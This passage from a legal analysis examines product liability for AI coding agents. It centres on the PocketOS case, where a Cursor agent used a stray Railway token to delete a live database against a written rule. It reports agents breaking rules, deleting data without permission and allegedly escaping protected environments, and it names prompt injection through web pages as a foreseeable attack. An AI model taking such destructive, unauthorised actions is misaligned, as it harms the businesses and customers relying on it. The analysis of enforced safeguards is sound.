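Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The owner of a deleted database can argue that the agent deleted everything despite an instruction not to delete anything. The seller would answer that reasonable buyers know that AI makes mistakes, and that the documentation warned them. A later section discusses whether a warning can replace a safer design. Product labels can also affect what consumers expect, since a buyer who switches on Cursor's "Enforce this rule" setting might reasonably expect something to enforce the rule.

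The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. Under § 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe." In practice, this is close to a negligence test.

California allows both tests because of *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load of lumber began to shift. He jumped off and was hit by a falling piece of timber. His experts said the loader should have had safety features such as stabilizing legs and a roll bar. The California Supreme Court held that he could win by showing that the loader was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. He could also win by showing that the design caused his injury, unless the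 manufacturer proved that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court put that burden on manufacturers because they hold most of the technical evidence.

| Test | What the claimant proves | What the seller proves |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and this caused the harm | Nothing, though it will usually offer evidence in reply |
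| Risk-utility under § 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design existed, leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe, and this caused the harm | Nothing, though it will usually offer evidence in reply |
| Risk-utility under *Barker* | The design caused the harm | The design's benefits outweighed its risks |

These differences could decide a case about an agent. The agent's developer knows how often its product deletes things it shouldn't, how many customers use approvals and how much time the approvals take. A claimant in a § 2(b) state has to obtain that information in litigation and build a case from it. In California, the developer loses on the issue if it can't produce convincing figures.

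California claimants can't always use the easier consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court reserved it for cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should at least be. Few jurors have given a coding agent access to a cloud account, so a court may well require the risk-utility test instead. Florida is friendlier to claimants because its supreme court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require claimants to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

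### The argument against relying on a prompt

Under the risk-utility test, the case against a seller that relied on a written rule has four premises:

- The seller knew or should have known that the agent would sometimes break the rule.
- An enforced control was feasible.
- The control would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
- The harm happened because the product lacked it.

The knowledge premise is usually the easiest for the claimant to prove. Sellers warn in their own documentation that models may not comply, researchers have measured how often they don't, and news outlets reported the Replit deletion in July 2025.

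In November 2026, four nonprofit groups made more serious allegations when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents left "supposedly protected environments" at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform. The groups have yet to prove this, and they are suing over unfair competition, not defective products. A product defect claimant also has to show that the risk was foreseeable when the seller supplied the product, so events in July 2026 can't show what Cursor should have foreseen when PocketOS lost its database in April.

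A seller could admit the general risk and still deny that anyone could have predicted the particular accident. Herbosch describes this problem for self-driving cars, where a victim may have to show that the maker should have tested for the specific kind of crash. For an agent, the difficulty depends on which alternative design the claimant proposes. A claimant who proposes more testing has to explain how the tests would have exposed this failure. A gate on deletions would hold the deletion however the agent came to attempt it, so nobody at Cursor needed to foresee that an agent would find a web-domain token in an unrelated file.

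### Vague rules and controls that only the customer can add

Sellers can fairly object on feasibility grounds that they can't write code for rules their customers haven't written yet, and that no software can decide whether an agent has broken a rule like "never guess".

But a claimant can argue that the design should have limited the harmful act, whether or not it enforced the customer's rule. The claimant may not even need to show that the agent broke a rule. The gap in PocketOS's git rule would be a serious problem for a claim that the agent disobeyed, but it matters much less to a claim about the missing gate, because the gate would have worked however the rule was worded.

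An agent developer has a stronger defense where only the customer could have installed the control, because the developer doesn't decide which passwords a business leaves in its files or where the business keeps its backups. But the developer does choose its software's default settings, including whether approvals are on when the customer first opens it.

The hardest disputes will probably involve a control that the seller offered and the customer declined. New York's highest court considered this problem in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), after a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra, and the bus company had turned it down because of the noise. The court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a product without the optional device is not defective if the buyer knows the product well and knows that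 the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own use.

Bus companies dislike noisy alarms for much the same reason developers dislike approval prompts. The *Scarangella* rule would fit well for a software company that read about the approvals and switched them off, but not for a small business that never learned of the setting. But the bus company could judge from experience how often its drivers reversed near people, whereas an agent's customers rarely know how often it attempts something destructive. If only the seller has those figures, the customers are not in a good position to weigh the risk.

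### What a gate has to save

Courts often judge whether a precaution's cost is reasonable using a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the cost of a precaution is best compared with the expected loss it prevents.

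Take an invented business whose agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year. It commits one destructive violation per 10,000 tasks, and each one costs $200,000. The expected loss is:

10,000 tasks × 1/10,000 × $200,000 = $200,000 a year

A confirmation gate that prevents 90% of these violations saves $180,000 a year. If the gate costs $60,000 a year, including staff time, the net gain is $120,000 a year, and a seller would struggle to defend leaving it out.

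The result is sensitive to every one of those numbers:

| Case | Expected loss without gate | Loss prevented | Cost of gate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $200,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 gain |
| One violation per 50,000 tasks | $40,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 loss |
| Gate costs $200,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 loss |
| Gate prevents only 25% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 loss |

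With the other figures unchanged, the gate stops being worthwhile when violations are rarer than one per 30,000 tasks, or when the gate costs more than $180,000. Since the violation rate in ordinary work is unknown, the gate could be worthwhile or not in a real case.

The $60,000 cost is easy to underestimate. Over 10,000 tasks it comes to $6 a task, or six minutes of work by someone who costs $60 an hour, and it doesn't include the cost of wrongly blocked work. If the gate stopped 5% of legitimate tasks and each stoppage cost the business $240, that would add $120,000 in costs and wipe out the whole gain. The seller's objection about lost usefulness is right for some agents, because a gate that stops most of an agent's normal work is not a reasonable alternative design.

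But the claimant chooses which alternative to propose, and will choose a cheap one. Suppose the gate interrupts only tasks that involve deleting something, which are one task in twenty, or 500 a year. At $6 each, the interruptions would cost $3,000 a year, plus the cost of building and maintaining the gate. But a gate this narrow would miss any deletion its software didn't recognize.

A seller also designs for all its customers at once. One customer's agent may work only on disposable copies, where requiring approval would waste time, while another's can access a live database. An approval step that is on by default but easy to turn off for low-risk work may suit both. The seller would also find it harder to dismiss this design as too burdensome, because customers who don't need the step can avoid most of the burden.

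The formula uses the loss that a seller could have foreseen when it chose the design. PocketOS got its data back, which reduces its damages, but that does not mean the missing control was reasonable, since other customers might recover nothing. The formula should still include the usual chance of recovery, which lowers the average loss.

### An agent that is safer than a person

Sellers will also argue that their agents make fewer destructive mistakes than the employees they replace. Suppose this is true, and that human engineers in the invented business would cause $400,000 in losses a year, while the agent causes $200,000. The gate would still prevent $180,000 of the agent's losses at a cost of $60,000.

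An agent that outperforms people may still be defective. Herbosch argues that sellers should have an incentive to keep improving such an agent, and that courts should compare the harm with what AI could reasonably have achieved. The wording of § 2(b) supports this view, because it compares the product with a better version of itself. Businesses also enforce controls on employees they trust. A reliable finance manager, for example, may still need a second signature on a large payment.

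Comparing the agent with a human helps the seller when the claimant's proposed alternative is to use no AI at all. Having a person do the job would mean giving up the speed and low cost that made the agent useful, and the person may make more mistakes.

Herbosch offers sellers a different argument, that full liability can discourage products whose benefits go largely to people who don't buy them. For example, self-driving cars that prevent accidents make other road users safer, who don't pay the manufacturer. This argument fits coding agents poorly because most of their benefits go to the business that pays for them, while some of the losses fall on that business's customers.

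### Whether the gate would have prevented the loss

Proving causation against an AI system is often considered impossible because nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular output. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate. They propose strict or no-fault liability schemes for particular industries and businesses instead of a search for causes.

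A claim about a missing gate avoids much of this difficulty. The claimant has to show that the model proposed the deletion and that the gate would have held the command, but not why the model proposed it. The claimant can usually prove the first point from the tool's logs, and engineers can test the second by running the same command against the proposed gate.

A human approver's decision is harder to predict. Herbosch discusses alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. If the employee supervising the agent had approved each of the previous 300 requests within a second, the seller could argue that the employee would have approved the 301st too. A control that needs no human decision, such as a token without permission to delete, avoids that argument. So does a delay before a deletion takes effect, provided that someone notices in time.

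### The three suppliers at PocketOS

The same test gives different results for Anthropic, Cursor and Railway in the PocketOS deletion. The economic loss rule could also bar any strict liability claim against them, and Herbosch notes that courts apply it consistently in product liability cases. The analysis below assumes that a court would treat lost data as damaged property.

Anthropic supplied the model, which makes it the maker of a component in someone else's product. According to the *Garcia* court, a component maker can be liable under Florida law if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. The court let the claim against Google proceed because the mother alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to Character A.I. and supplied computing services fitted to its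 needs. Making similar technology publicly available would not have been enough.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic helped design Cursor's harness, so PocketOS would need to show that the model itself was defective. Some models break rules far more often than others, which is some evidence that better compliance is achievable. But a rival model that breaks fewer rules may be worse at the work, and PocketOS would have trouble identifying what Anthropic should have done differently in training. PocketOS could not rely on the lack of a confirmation gate either, because the gate would be part of software that Anthropic did not write. The design claim against Anthropic is therefore the weakest of the three. It would be much stronger if the agent had been Claude Code, because Anthropic also builds that harness.

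Cursor built the harness, and customers install its program on their own computers, which helps the argument that it sold a product. Cursor could have the harness hold risky commands for approval, but it is hard to specify which commands count as risky. A check that covered only familiar deletion commands would have let the web request to Railway through. PocketOS could propose a broader control, such as requiring the agent to ask before it contacts any outside service the user hasn't approved. That would probably have stopped the deletion, but it would also interrupt users more often.

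If PocketOS had turned off an approval that would have caught the request, Cursor could rely on the reasoning in *Scarangella*. If approvals were on and the request went through anyway, PocketOS would have a good argument that the approval gate was badly designed.

The safer design is easiest to identify at Railway, which delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours and could plainly have done the same for its API. The delay would have inconvenienced most customers very little, and it would have protected them against human mistakes and stolen tokens as well as agents. Railway could have provided that delay or a domain-only token without knowing what PocketOS had written in its prompt.

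Railway, however, is also the supplier least likely to have sold a product. It rents out computing and storage that it runs for its customers, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a service. PocketOS could argue, following *Garcia*, that the deletion function was a defective software feature. If that argument failed, PocketOS would have to prove that Railway was negligent.

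## Failure to warn: what developers must disclose, and whether a prompt works like a warning

Agent developers already warn customers that models break written rules, and a developer facing a design claim will show those warnings to the court. The warnings are a fairly good defense against a customer's claim that the developer never disclosed the risk, but in most states they are a poor defense for leaving out a gate that would have worked. Much of the same reasoning applies to prompts.

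### What an adequate disclosure would contain

Under § 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. This is close to a negligence test, as *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes. Sellers generally have to disclose risks they knew or should have known about.

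Failure-to-warn claims are easy to make, because after any accident someone can think of a warning that might have prevented it. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Restatement's product rules, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" and complain that claimants can reach a jury on rhetoric alone. A plaintiff suing over an agent should therefore specify what the seller left out. To decide how far to trust a written rule, a deployer needs to know that the agent may break it, how often, under what conditions, and which permissions would make a breach especially damaging.

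Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* describes rules as "suggestions, not guarantees" and tells customers to back up any essential rule with hooks, which are scripts that run before an action and can block it. It gives no failure rate. Most buyers have a rough idea of how dangerous a circular saw is but not of how dangerous an agent is, which weakens a developer's possible reply that nobody expects a saw's label to list injury rates. A single average failure rate could also mislead buyers, because the models that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules far more often when the rule was in an internal document than when the user stated it. A useful disclosure would give separate figures for the two.

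Cursor explains permissions well: "If your account can delete files, agents can delete files". Railway explained its tokens less well. Crane complains that nothing in the steps for creating a token warned him that one for managing web domains could also delete a production volume. Railway's documentation did disclose that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but he considered that fact buried. A warning about a token's powers belongs on the screen where the customer creates it, so PocketOS's failure-to-warn case looks stronger against Railway than against Cursor.

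Cursor's warnings aren't always clear, though. In a later version of the same page, Cursor says that by default it requires approval before any terminal command. A few lines later, it gives the default as "Auto-review", in which some commands run without a person seeing them and a language model decides whether to allow others. A customer who reads both passages can't tell which default applies.

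A feature's name can also mislead users. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder. According to a reply that appears to come from staff, Cursor's "External-File Protection" covers only the tools for editing and writing files, so it doesn't block delete commands in the terminal. Someone who had switched it on could reasonably have expected it to block them.

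### Telling customers about the safer option

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered what a warning is for. Luis Liriano was seventeen and a week into his job when a meat grinder caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but the guard had come off while Liriano's employer owned it, and the grinder had no notice that it should be used with one. The trial judge dismissed his other claims, but he won on failure to warn.

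Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. The court answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the same thing. A driver who can see a steep hill doesn't need a sign saying it's steep, but may change routes if a sign points to a flatter road. Similarly, workers who understood the danger of the grinder might not have known that guards existed or that they could ask for one.

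Most general warnings about AI identify a risk without saying how to avoid it. A business that already knows agents make mistakes would benefit more from learning that a hook can block deletions, or that a narrower token is available. Before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic told Claude Code users that their instructions were "context, not enforced configuration". It now also gives them the more useful advice to use a hook to block an action regardless of what Claude decides.

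Applied to an agent, an adequate disclosure might look like this:

| Subject | Example of what a seller could write |
|---|---|
| Rules can fail | The agent may break any written rule, including yours. |
| Frequency | In our tests of this model, it broke deletion rules in a stated share of the tasks where the rule blocked the goal. |
| Conditions | Violations are more common when the rule is in a document the agent has to look up. |
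| Permissions | This token can delete your live database and its backups. |
| Safer option | This hook holds every recognized deletion for approval. Switch it on here. |

The last row is less helpful if the customer can't get the control. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* says that most of the enforcement tools it describes, such as organization-wide policies, are features of the company's Enterprise plan.

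A claimant also has to show that the missing warning made a difference. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, Hobart objected that Liriano had no evidence he would have heeded a warning. The court held that when carelessness greatly increases the chance of a particular injury and that injury happens, the defendant has to produce evidence that the carelessness wasn't the cause. Bowbeer and Killoran's article, also titled *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, discusses the case and the "heeding presumption", under which courts assume people would have followed an adequate warning.

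PocketOS may not need that presumption against Railway. Crane wrote that if his company had known what the token could do, "we would never have stored it." He wrote this after the loss and with a claim in mind, but it is believable, since PocketOS needed the token only for web domains. It is harder to see what another warning from Cursor would have changed, because Cursor had already warned, in an older version of its security page published before the deletion, that AI may behave in unexpected ways.

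A plaintiff who wins on failure to warn may also recover little from the seller. In Liriano's case, the jury assigned 5% of the liability to the seller, Hobart, and 95% to Liriano's employer.

### Customers who already knew

A seller generally doesn't have to warn about an obvious danger. *Indiana's Obvious Danger Rule for Products Liability* describes the older version of this rule, under which manufacturers had a duty only to avoid hidden defects and concealed dangers. By 2026 it was obvious to most businesses that AI makes mistakes, but not that a token created for web domains could erase a database.

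The sophisticated-user doctrine applies to people whose training should have taught them about the risk. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled against an air-conditioning technician who said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. The court asked what trained technicians should know, so it didn't matter whether Johnson himself knew. A court could likewise expect a software company such as PocketOS to know that models disobey instructions and that credentials shouldn't be stored where an agent can find them. It would expect less of a hair salon that uses an agent to manage bookings, and a developer that sells to both has to warn both.

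The learned-intermediary doctrine comes from prescription drugs. A drug company normally warns the doctor, who decides what is suitable for the patient, and doesn't have to warn the patient directly. An agent developer would like to warn only the deployer. This makes sense for PocketOS's customers, because a car-rental business could do nothing with a warning about Cursor's settings. But a doctor has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest, while a deployer may want the cheaper setup. In Liriano's case, New York's highest court had said that the need for a warning depends on what the injured worker knew, not on what the employer knew. Outside medicine, a developer shouldn't count on the deployer's knowledge to defeat a claim by someone else.

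Press coverage of agents deleting data helps a seller argue that its customers knew of the risk, and a deployer that reads the technology press will struggle to deny it. Nolan (2025) reported the Replit deletion in Fortune, in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, nine months before PocketOS lost its data. Later coverage includes Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

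But a deployer can't learn from such a headline how often its own agent breaks rules or what its tokens can do, so publicity mostly weakens the vaguest failure-to-warn claims. Publicity also hurts sellers, because they read the same news. In September 2026 Anthropic warned investors that its agents could cause harm while acting for users and expose it to large, unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A company that has written this in a prospectus will have trouble convincing a jury that a later accident was unforeseeable.

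Deployers face the same problem when their own customers sue. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. If a deployer relies on news coverage to prove what Cursor knew, its customers can cite the same coverage as evidence of what the deployer knew.

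### Why a warning rarely replaces a safer design

American courts once gave warnings more weight. Under comment j to § 402A of the previous Restatement, published in 1965, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe when the user followed the warning was not defective.

The Texas Supreme Court rejected this approach by five votes to four in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A prominent label on the tire warned against that combination and against leaning over the tire while inflating it, which Martinez also did. The label included a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. His lawyers argued that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. They didn't criticize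 the label. Competitors were already using a stronger bead, and Goodrich adopted it in some of its tires a year after making this one. The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible, and the court upheld the finding of a defect.

The court relied on comment l to § 2 of the newer Restatement, under which warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." If a seller can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so instead of using a warning that "leaves a significant residuum of such risks". If the seller can't reasonably change the design, an adequate warning is normally enough.

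The majority denied that it was making warnings irrelevant. A jury still weighs them along with the product's risks and benefits. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, the same court held that a safer alternative isn't enough by itself, because the product's risks must also outweigh its usefulness. A judge can sometimes decide that point instead of a jury.

Not every court has followed the newer rule. In *Hickerson v. Yamaha*, a federal appeals court applying South Carolina law held that an adequate warning defeated a design claim over a jet ski. Moore and Lewis (2021) point out in *Remove Child Before Washing* that the court relied on the old comment j without considering that South Carolina's supreme court had adopted the newer Restatement's test for design defects. An agent developer would still cite *Hickerson* in South Carolina.

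Moore and Lewis also say that safety engineers first remove a hazard if possible, otherwise put a guard on it, and warn only about what remains. For an agent, that would mean withholding permission to delete, adding a confirmation gate where the agent needs to delete, and relying on written text last.

*Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) makes a reasonable case for letting buyers choose less safe products, arguing that consumers benefit from a range that includes cheaper and riskier ones. With a clear warning, a customer who has nothing valuable at risk can knowingly choose an agent without gates. But the car-rental businesses never chose PocketOS's agent and probably didn't know it existed.

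### The comparison with a prompt

Like a warning label, a prompt prevents harm only if its reader complies. According to comment l, people may not follow a warning because it doesn't reach them, they aren't paying attention, or they don't care enough. Agents can similarly lose an instruction during a long session or break it when it gets in the way of a target. The causes are presumably different, but in both cases the seller can't rely on the instruction being followed.

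The tire case parallels PocketOS in another way. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches and the warning didn't apply. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Whether or not that was the real cause, written rules often fail because a reader who is willing to follow them doesn't realize they apply. The stronger bead would have worked whatever Martinez believed about the rim, just as a gate would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent assumed.

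An agent developer arguably shouldn't be able to rely on a sentence in a prompt where a gate in the software was practical, if a tire maker can't rely on a warning label where a stronger bead was practical. This argument is only an analogy, and courts have not yet ruled on it.

A system prompt is probably part of the product's design rather than a warning, because a component of the product reads it, so comment l doesn't strictly apply. But this leaves the seller worse off. Goodrich could argue that Martinez had been careless, whereas when an agent ignores a system prompt, the failure is in the seller's own product. The court would also compare the prompt directly with a gate, as two ways of designing the same safeguard, and researchers can measure how often each one fails.

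The objection is stronger when the deployer wrote the rule, as PocketOS apparently did with its ban on guessing. A claim against Cursor would then have to focus on the product's default protections.

Developers can also argue that they can train a model to obey, while a tire company can't train its customers. This argument has force because comment l disfavors warnings only when they leave a significant risk. Lee and colleagues found that some models already break rules far less often than others. Concrete wording also makes Anthropic's agent follow instructions more reliably, so the company advises users to write "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

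A developer with good test results for its own product should get credit for them. The Texas court accepted that the small number of reported accidents with Goodrich's newer label was relevant evidence that might have persuaded many juries. But the tests would have to use rules and tasks like those in the accident. Even a 1% failure rate is high if each failure destroys a database. A developer that trains its agent to obey can also still add a gate.

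Finally, some rules can't be written as code. Under comment l, a warning is normally enough where no safer design is practical. Prescription drugs are the best-known example. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2023) describes how comment k to the old § 402A for a time largely barred claims that a drug's design was defective, because some useful drugs are unavoidably unsafe and their makers can only be expected to prepare them properly and warn about them. A developer could make the same argument about language models. It would be reasonable for a rule like "never guess", but not for a rule that software can enforce.

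The same distinction matters when a deployer ignores the seller's documentation. In Compliance Magazine quotes a treatise in which Professor Owen writes that ignoring a warning should ordinarily bar recovery if the danger was evident, the disobedience was a substantial cause of the harm, and the maker had no simple way to design the danger out. Cursor could use that argument if the only practical protection was a setting that its customer had switched off. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, so it could not claim that it had no simple way to design the danger out.

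### Safety claims in marketing

A seller that promised more protection than it delivered may be liable even if its design was reasonable and its warnings were adequate. Crane accuses Cursor of overpromising in this way. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might damage production environments. He adds that Cursor emphasizes human approval for privileged operations on its blog and markets Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves the plan.

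Neither *LLM Safety and Controls* nor Cursor's *Agent Security* uses the phrase "Destructive Guardrails". The closest match is the description of hooks, which are scripts that can block a command that would delete a database table. A customer has to write these scripts or install someone else's. *Hooks for security and platform teams*, a post on Cursor's blog by Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak, promotes hooks as a way for organizations to control the agent. If Crane was quoting a description of hooks, the claim was true, but only for customers who had set them up.

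The word "can" matters here. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* paraphrases Crane as complaining about guardrails that "prevent" these commands. Saying that a feature prevents deletions promises a result, but saying it can stop them may only describe an option.

Lawyers call such a promise an express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a sales law that nearly every state has adopted, a seller gives one by stating a fact or making a promise about goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but general praise doesn't count. "The safest coding agent" would probably be praise, but a court can check a statement like "the agent can't change anything until you approve the plan." Courts disagree about whether subscription software counts as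 goods.

A seller can be liable for breaking a specific promise about a product even if the product's danger is commonly known. In Texas, for example, a statute gives sellers a defense for products with commonly known dangers, such as alcohol and tobacco, but the defense doesn't apply to claims for breach of an express warranty. A warranty claim is also useful to PocketOS because the economic loss rule doesn't block contract claims, though the terms of service may limit them. A warranty claim probably wouldn't help the car-rental businesses.

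PocketOS's best evidence may be Cursor's statement in *Agent Security*, which Crane doesn't quote, that agents "cannot make arbitrary network requests with default settings." The agent deleted the volume by running a terminal command that sent a web request to Railway. The statement might still be accurate, because according to the same page, a person has to approve terminal commands by default. PocketOS would have to show that the statement was online before the deletion and that PocketOS was using the default settings.

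Plan Mode could support a stronger claim by a different customer. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member admitted to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", after an agent ran commands even though the user had told it not to run anything. A customer who chose Plan Mode because it was supposed to be read-only could cite both a specific promise and an admission that the mode had failed. Crane doesn't say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode.

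Misrepresentation is a tort claim over a false statement of fact. The claimant usually has to prove that it reasonably relied on the statement, and that the seller either made it carelessly or, for fraud, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Reliance would be the hard part for PocketOS to prove, because Crane lists Cursor's safety statements but doesn't mention when he first read them. Any he first read after the deletion can't have influenced his choice of product.

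Marketing that is too vague to count as a promise may still support PocketOS's design claim. Under comment f to § 2, which the Texas court quoted in the tire case, a jury deciding whether a design was reasonably safe can consider consumers' expectations, including those created by the seller's marketing.

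## Foreseeable misuse, intervening causes and the defence that the AI acted alone

A seller whose warnings don't protect it will usually try to blame someone else. It may argue that the user gave the agent too much access, that an attacker tricked the agent, or that the agent did something nobody could have predicted. American courts have dealt with versions of the first two arguments for decades, in cases about machinery, road works and stolen chemicals. The third is newer. California has barred one form of it by statute, and two lawsuits over a break-in by OpenAI's agents may show how much of it courts will still accept.

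### Misuse by people and misbehavior by agents

Misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend. Lawyers call misuse foreseeable if the maker should have expected it, and the maker has to allow for such misuse in the design and the warnings. For example, people stand on chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective.

Some AI lawsuits are about foreseeable misuse. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a suit against OpenAI by a woman who says she suffered sustained harassment and threats. She alleges that the company owed her reasonable care in deciding whether to keep providing ChatGPT to users who were likely to endanger others. Her theory is negligent entrustment, which is also used to sue someone who lends a car to a drunk driver.

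In the PocketOS deletion, a customer gave Cursor a routine task of the kind it was sold for, and the agent deleted the database. This was not misuse, because the customer did nothing wrong by assigning the work.

A court can treat a person's act as a separate cause between the seller's mistake and the harm, but it is much harder to treat the agent's act that way. When a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer can't call the brakes an outside event, because they are part of what it sold. Cursor has the same difficulty with its agent. So does PocketOS if its own customers sue, because it chose to deploy the agent.

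Railway is better placed to make the argument. The agent was a customer's tool, not part of Railway's service, so Railway can plausibly describe the deletion command as an outside event. That only helps if Railway had no reason to expect such commands, but its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, presumably because they sometimes delete things by mistake.

### How precisely a seller has to foresee the harm

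Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact steps that led to it. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed through a wooden barricade into a road excavation. The car hit a worker and a kettle of boiling enamel, which splashed over him and set him alight. The contractor argued that the driver's carelessness was the real cause. The court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, even if it hadn't foreseen the seizure or the enamel, because proper barriers should have prevented a car from entering the work site.

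This weakens a seller's argument that its agent took an unpredictable route. But it leaves open how generally to describe the harm, which can decide the case. Nobody at Cursor could have predicted that an agent would respond to a credential mismatch by finding a web-domain token in an unrelated file and using it to delete a storage volume. The loss was unforeseeable when described in that much detail, but a description as general as "software cost a business money" would make this and almost any other loss foreseeable.

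A sensible way to choose is to ask what harm the missing precaution was meant to prevent. The American Law Institute's newer Restatement on physical and emotional harm takes this approach in § 29, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A confirmation gate on deletions is meant to prevent unwanted deletions, so the question is whether Cursor should have foreseen that its agent might delete live data without permission. By April 2026 it fairly clearly should have, since Replit's agent had done the same nine months earlier.

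The same approach also protects sellers. In *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car* (1978), a company rented out a car with a trunk lid that kept flying open. The customer parked and was trying to close the lid when another car hit him. The same New York court held that the rental company should have foreseen his attempts to close the lid, but not the collision. Suppose an employee of one of PocketOS's customers went out to search the parking lot for a car that was missing from the bookings, and a driver ran them over. The missing gate would be one reason the employee was there, but a gate on deletions isn't meant to guard against people being run over.

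### Acts a seller might blame

When a person's act contributes to the loss, a court may have to decide separately whether the seller should have foreseen the act, whether it was a superseding cause, and whether it was a substantial modification. A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts are reluctant to find one when the later act is the danger that the earlier wrongdoer should have guarded against. A substantial modification is a change made after sale that turns a reasonably safe product into a dangerous one.

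The likely answers for an agent developer depend on the act:

| Act | Foreseeable? | Superseding cause? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user grants excessive permissions | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| A user tells the agent never to stop | Yes | Very unlikely | No |
| A user switches off approvals in the settings | Yes | Unlikely | Doubtful, since the seller supplied the switch |
| A user rewrites the software to remove a block | Sometimes | Possibly | Probably |
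| An attacker plants instructions in a web page | Yes, as a type of attack | Unlikely if a practical safeguard was missing | No |

These predictions are based on older cases about other products. Even if an act does not excuse the seller, it can reduce the damages recovered by the person responsible for it. A later section on dividing the loss covers this.

### Excessive permissions

Giving software more access than it needs is one of the most common mistakes in computing. An agent developer will struggle to argue that it didn't expect customers to do this, especially if, like Cursor, it warns them about it.

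The argument is weaker still for a tool provider whose setup encourages the mistake. Railway conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the job needed. A customer who creates a token that way is using the service as expected.

Granting a permission does not modify the software, because the customer is choosing from options that the seller built. A user who grants broad access to a production system after reading a specific warning has a weaker claim, but mainly because of the user's own fault.

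PocketOS is a slightly different case, because nobody seems to have granted the agent the token. The company left it in a file that the agent could read. A court could compare this to leaving a key in an unlocked drawer, which is careless but hardly extraordinary. Coding agents read files as part of their work, so a developer should expect its product to come across credentials that customers never meant it to use.

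### Telling the agent never to stop

An instruction such as "keep going until everything works" is even less likely to excuse the developer. Users want agents to finish long tasks without supervision, and companies sell agents for that purpose. In tests by Lee and colleagues, pressure to persist nearly doubled violations of rules the user had stated, which suggests that developers should also expect such instructions to make violations more likely.

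The developer could argue that the user caused the problem by giving conflicting instructions. If the same person writes "never delete data without asking" and "don't stop for anything", the second instruction could mean that the agent shouldn't wait for approval. But most instructions to persist aren't that extreme. A manager who tells an employee to finish a report by Friday hasn't authorized the employee to forge a signature, and a user who tells an agent to finish the job wouldn't expect this to cancel the safety rules.

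If the user instead writes that the agent may ignore its restrictions, and the agent then deletes the data, it has arguably followed its instructions. The user would have little to complain about, but a customer of the user's business might still ask why the product let one sentence remove the only protection.

### Restrictions that a user switches off or removes

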